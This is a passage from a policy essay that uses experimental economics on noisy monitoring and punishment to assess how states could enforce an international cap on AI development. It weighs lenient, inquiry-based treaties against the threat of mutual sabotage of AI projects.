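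A state that punishes another by resuming AI development can't undo that development later. Cartel members can fight a price war for ten weeks and then restore the old price, but a government that had spent a year training larger models would still have those models, and the knowledge of how to make them, after it went back to the cap. Players in the experiments return to the original game when they forgive each other, while the two states would be in a new game where either might be much closer to the danger that the cap was supposed to prevent.

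The experiments didn't test anything like an attack on a data centre. Players in Sydney could at worst lose money in a round, so we can't infer from the strong fines that worked there how a government would respond to the destruction of its power plants.

An agreement would have no announced last round, which favours cooperation. But leaders might expect AI itself to end the game. If they expect the race to last five years on average, the chance that the game continues for another year is 80 percent, barely above the 76 percent that the permanent trigger needs in the four-player game when one cooperator in ten is falsely reported.

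More frequent reports would help. With a report every quarter instead of every year, the chance of reaching the next one rises to about 95 percent, and a state that cheats profits for three months instead of twelve before anyone can respond. This works only if quarterly reports are about as accurate as annual ones.

### If one breach could decide the race

No experiment with errors let a player win everything with a single defection. In the Harvard experiment, a lenient player risked little by cooperating for one extra round and stood to gain much more if the partner was honest. But if an undetected breach could give one state a permanent advantage, a lenient rival might have no later chance to recover.

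The harm from leniency then depends on how many reports arrive before the breach succeeds. The table assumes that each report has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, whether or not there is a breach, and that errors are independent. A rival either acts on the first report of a breach or waits for a second.

| Reports before a breach succeeds | Breach escapes, rival acts on first bad report | Breach escapes, rival waits for two | Complying state accused, rival acts on first | Complying state accused, rival waits for two |
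|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 34% | 5.2% |

If only one report arrives before a breach succeeds, a rival that waits for a second bad report before responding always loses. If four arrive, waiting for a second bad report misses one breach in 270 and cuts the risk of a wrongful accusation from 34 percent to about 5 percent. Leniency is therefore dangerous when a breach is both decisive and quick. When reports are quarterly and a breach takes a year to succeed, a rival has time to wait for more evidence.

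However, assuming that errors are independent makes both rules look better than they are. A state that hides a breach well will probably escape detection in every report, not just one. If inspectors cannot detect one breach in ten, four reports will miss that breach just as one would, and no rule about how to respond to bad reports will make any difference to it.

The stakes also determine how much proof a government should want. Call the harm from a breach that nobody stops D, and the harm from punishing a state that had complied W. A government that cares only about expected harm should act when the probability of a breach is above

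W / (W + D).

If acting against a compliant rival does as much harm as leaving a breach unstopped, a government should act when a breach is more likely than not. If an unstopped breach is a hundred times worse, it should act when the chance of a breach is above 1 percent. If the government initially gives its rival a 2 percent chance of being in breach, one bad report of the kind in the table raises that to 16 percent, a second independent one to 62 percent and a third to 94 percent. With equal harms, the government should wait for the second report. When an unstopped breach is a hundred times worse, it should act before any report arrives, because 2 percent is already above the 1 percent threshold.

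So if a government believes that a breach would be decisive and that punishing by mistake is comparatively harmless, evidence won't affect its decision about whether to punish. That conclusion is hard to accept, but it follows from the arithmetic unless a breach is less decisive than the government fears or a wrongful punishment is much worse than it believes.

### Tolerance, inquiry and high standards of proof

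The case for restraint in punishing draws on the strongest results in the literature. Wrongful fines discouraged cooperators in Bonn and Sydney, fines without good information often left groups poorer, and lenient strategies earned the most in pairs where cooperation paid well. A treaty based on these results would respond to a first bad report with questions, let the accused state answer, and save sanctions for cases that several kinds of evidence support. The Paris Call takes parts of this approach by relying on reporting, early warning and outside evaluation.

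The evidence better supports investigating apparent breaches than only tolerating them. When accurate reports were cheap in the Hamburg experiment, they undid most of the damage fines had caused, and groups contributed more after they visibly paid to check on one another. So inspections may deter breaches even when they find nothing. Players bought little accuracy when it was expensive, but treaty members could share the cost of an inspectorate.

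Experiments offer less support for a high standard of proof, and none has imposed one. In Utrecht, players who needed others to agree before a fine took effect tried less often to punish apparent defectors when reports were noisy, and the option to punish did not increase cooperation. A treaty that required near-certainty could fail in the same way if members stopped bringing cases because they expected to lose them. In Gallo and colleagues' networks, players kept links to partners with very poor records, which is another reason for caution.

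The approach also needs time. In the table above, it works when three or four reports arrive before a breach succeeds, but fails when only one arrives. People who favour tolerance therefore need to show that a cap would give early warning of a breach.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on fear instead of trust to limit AI. They expect that rivals would sabotage a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

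The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* briefly sets out the argument. A state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Rivals have reason to stop the project either way, perhaps by cyberattack, and the threat alone might be enough. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes more ways to stop a project, including physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure.

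Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone approves, and the task is to make it stable.

The sabotage proposal has some advantages over the fines used in experiments. A selfish player has no reason to pay to fine someone else, but a state that sabotages a rival's project protects itself, which makes the threat easier to believe. Sabotage can also stop a breach before the violator benefits, whereas a laboratory fine leaves the defector with the gain and takes something else away. This second difference matters more for a decisive breach, because fines can only work by deterrence and sabotage may succeed even against a state that nobody could deter.

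As deterrence, it faces the arithmetic of uncertain enforcement. Suppose that a state gains G if its breach succeeds and loses L if its rivals detect and stop the project, which happens with probability q. The threat deters it only if

q × L > (1 − q) × G.

If the gain and the loss are equal, q must be above one half to deter a breach. If success is worth ten times the loss, q must be above 91 percent. In that case, rivals who detect only 90 percent of breaches can't deter them, even if every act of sabotage works. Sousa's experiment showed the same pattern on a small scale, as contributions declined when fines rarely took effect.

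False alarms are the larger worry. Hendrycks and Khoja write of states sabotaging projects that they "perceived as imminent threats", so a mistaken perception could lead to an attack on an innocent project. With the figures assumed above, the chance of a breach after one bad report is 16 percent. Sabotage on that evidence makes sense only if an unstopped breach would be more than about five times as harmful as an attack on an innocent project. A cyberattack that delays a training run for a month might easily meet that condition, but a missile strike that could start a war might not.

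The experiments also give some reason to expect retaliation. Some of Engelmann and Nikiforakis's groups began feuding once players could avenge a fine. A state that had been complying would be especially likely to see an attack as aggression. It would also have reason to move its legal projects underground, which would make the next round of reports worse. Better information would not necessarily reduce retaliation. When Bao and colleagues gave pairs a way to prove that one side had defected, players retaliated more and cooperated no more than before.

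Under noise in Sydney, strong fines performed better than moderate ones, but groups with strong fines did not clearly earn more than groups without fines, and they paid for wrongful punishments round after round. Supporters of sabotage might cite the advantage over moderate fines as evidence for severity, but two nuclear powers can't count on surviving repeated wrongful punishments.

Sabotage threats and tolerant treaties have more in common than their rhetoric suggests. A sabotage threat is safer if governments can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, which takes much the same inspections, chip records and communication channels as a tolerant treaty. The two approaches differ most over what a state should do in the weeks after a worrying report, before it has a reliable one.

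### A race that happens only once

Both approaches face a deeper objection. Leniency, trigger strategies and fines all rely on players holding back now to protect what they can earn later, but the winner of a race to a decisive capability may have no reason to care how the others respond. In that case only one round matters, and nobody knows beforehand which one it is.

The objection is strong if AI progress accumulates. Laboratory players face the same choice in every round, but each year of AI development changes what a state could achieve by breaching the limits the next year. Even if cooperation lasts ten years, it could become more fragile as hardware improves, because a complying state would need less secret work to gain a decisive lead. The closest experimental parallel is a game with a known end, where cooperation without fines usually declines as the end approaches.

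The idea that the winner takes everything is an assumption, and the danger of losing control is a reason to doubt it. If leaders believed that whoever built superintelligence first would probably lose control of it, they would see no benefit in being first. Each state would then prefer to hold back as long as the others did, so cooperation would depend on states trusting each other to hold back. A false alarm might matter more by causing panic than by creating temptation. Experiments on strategic uncertainty would be more relevant to this situation than experiments on punishment.

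Governments could also set a cap that turns the game into a repeated one. If the cap is far below the level anyone thinks decisive, a state must break it many times, or for a long time, to gain much. Inspectors would get several chances to notice, and rivals could take time to investigate. The nuclear powers' 150-kiloton limit on tests was similar, because a single larger test offered little military gain.

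A low cap forbids more useful research and gives every member a larger temptation to cheat a little. It also relies on governments knowing roughly where the decisive level lies. In the climate games, groups usually avoided catastrophe only when they knew the exact threshold, and for AI even the range is in dispute.
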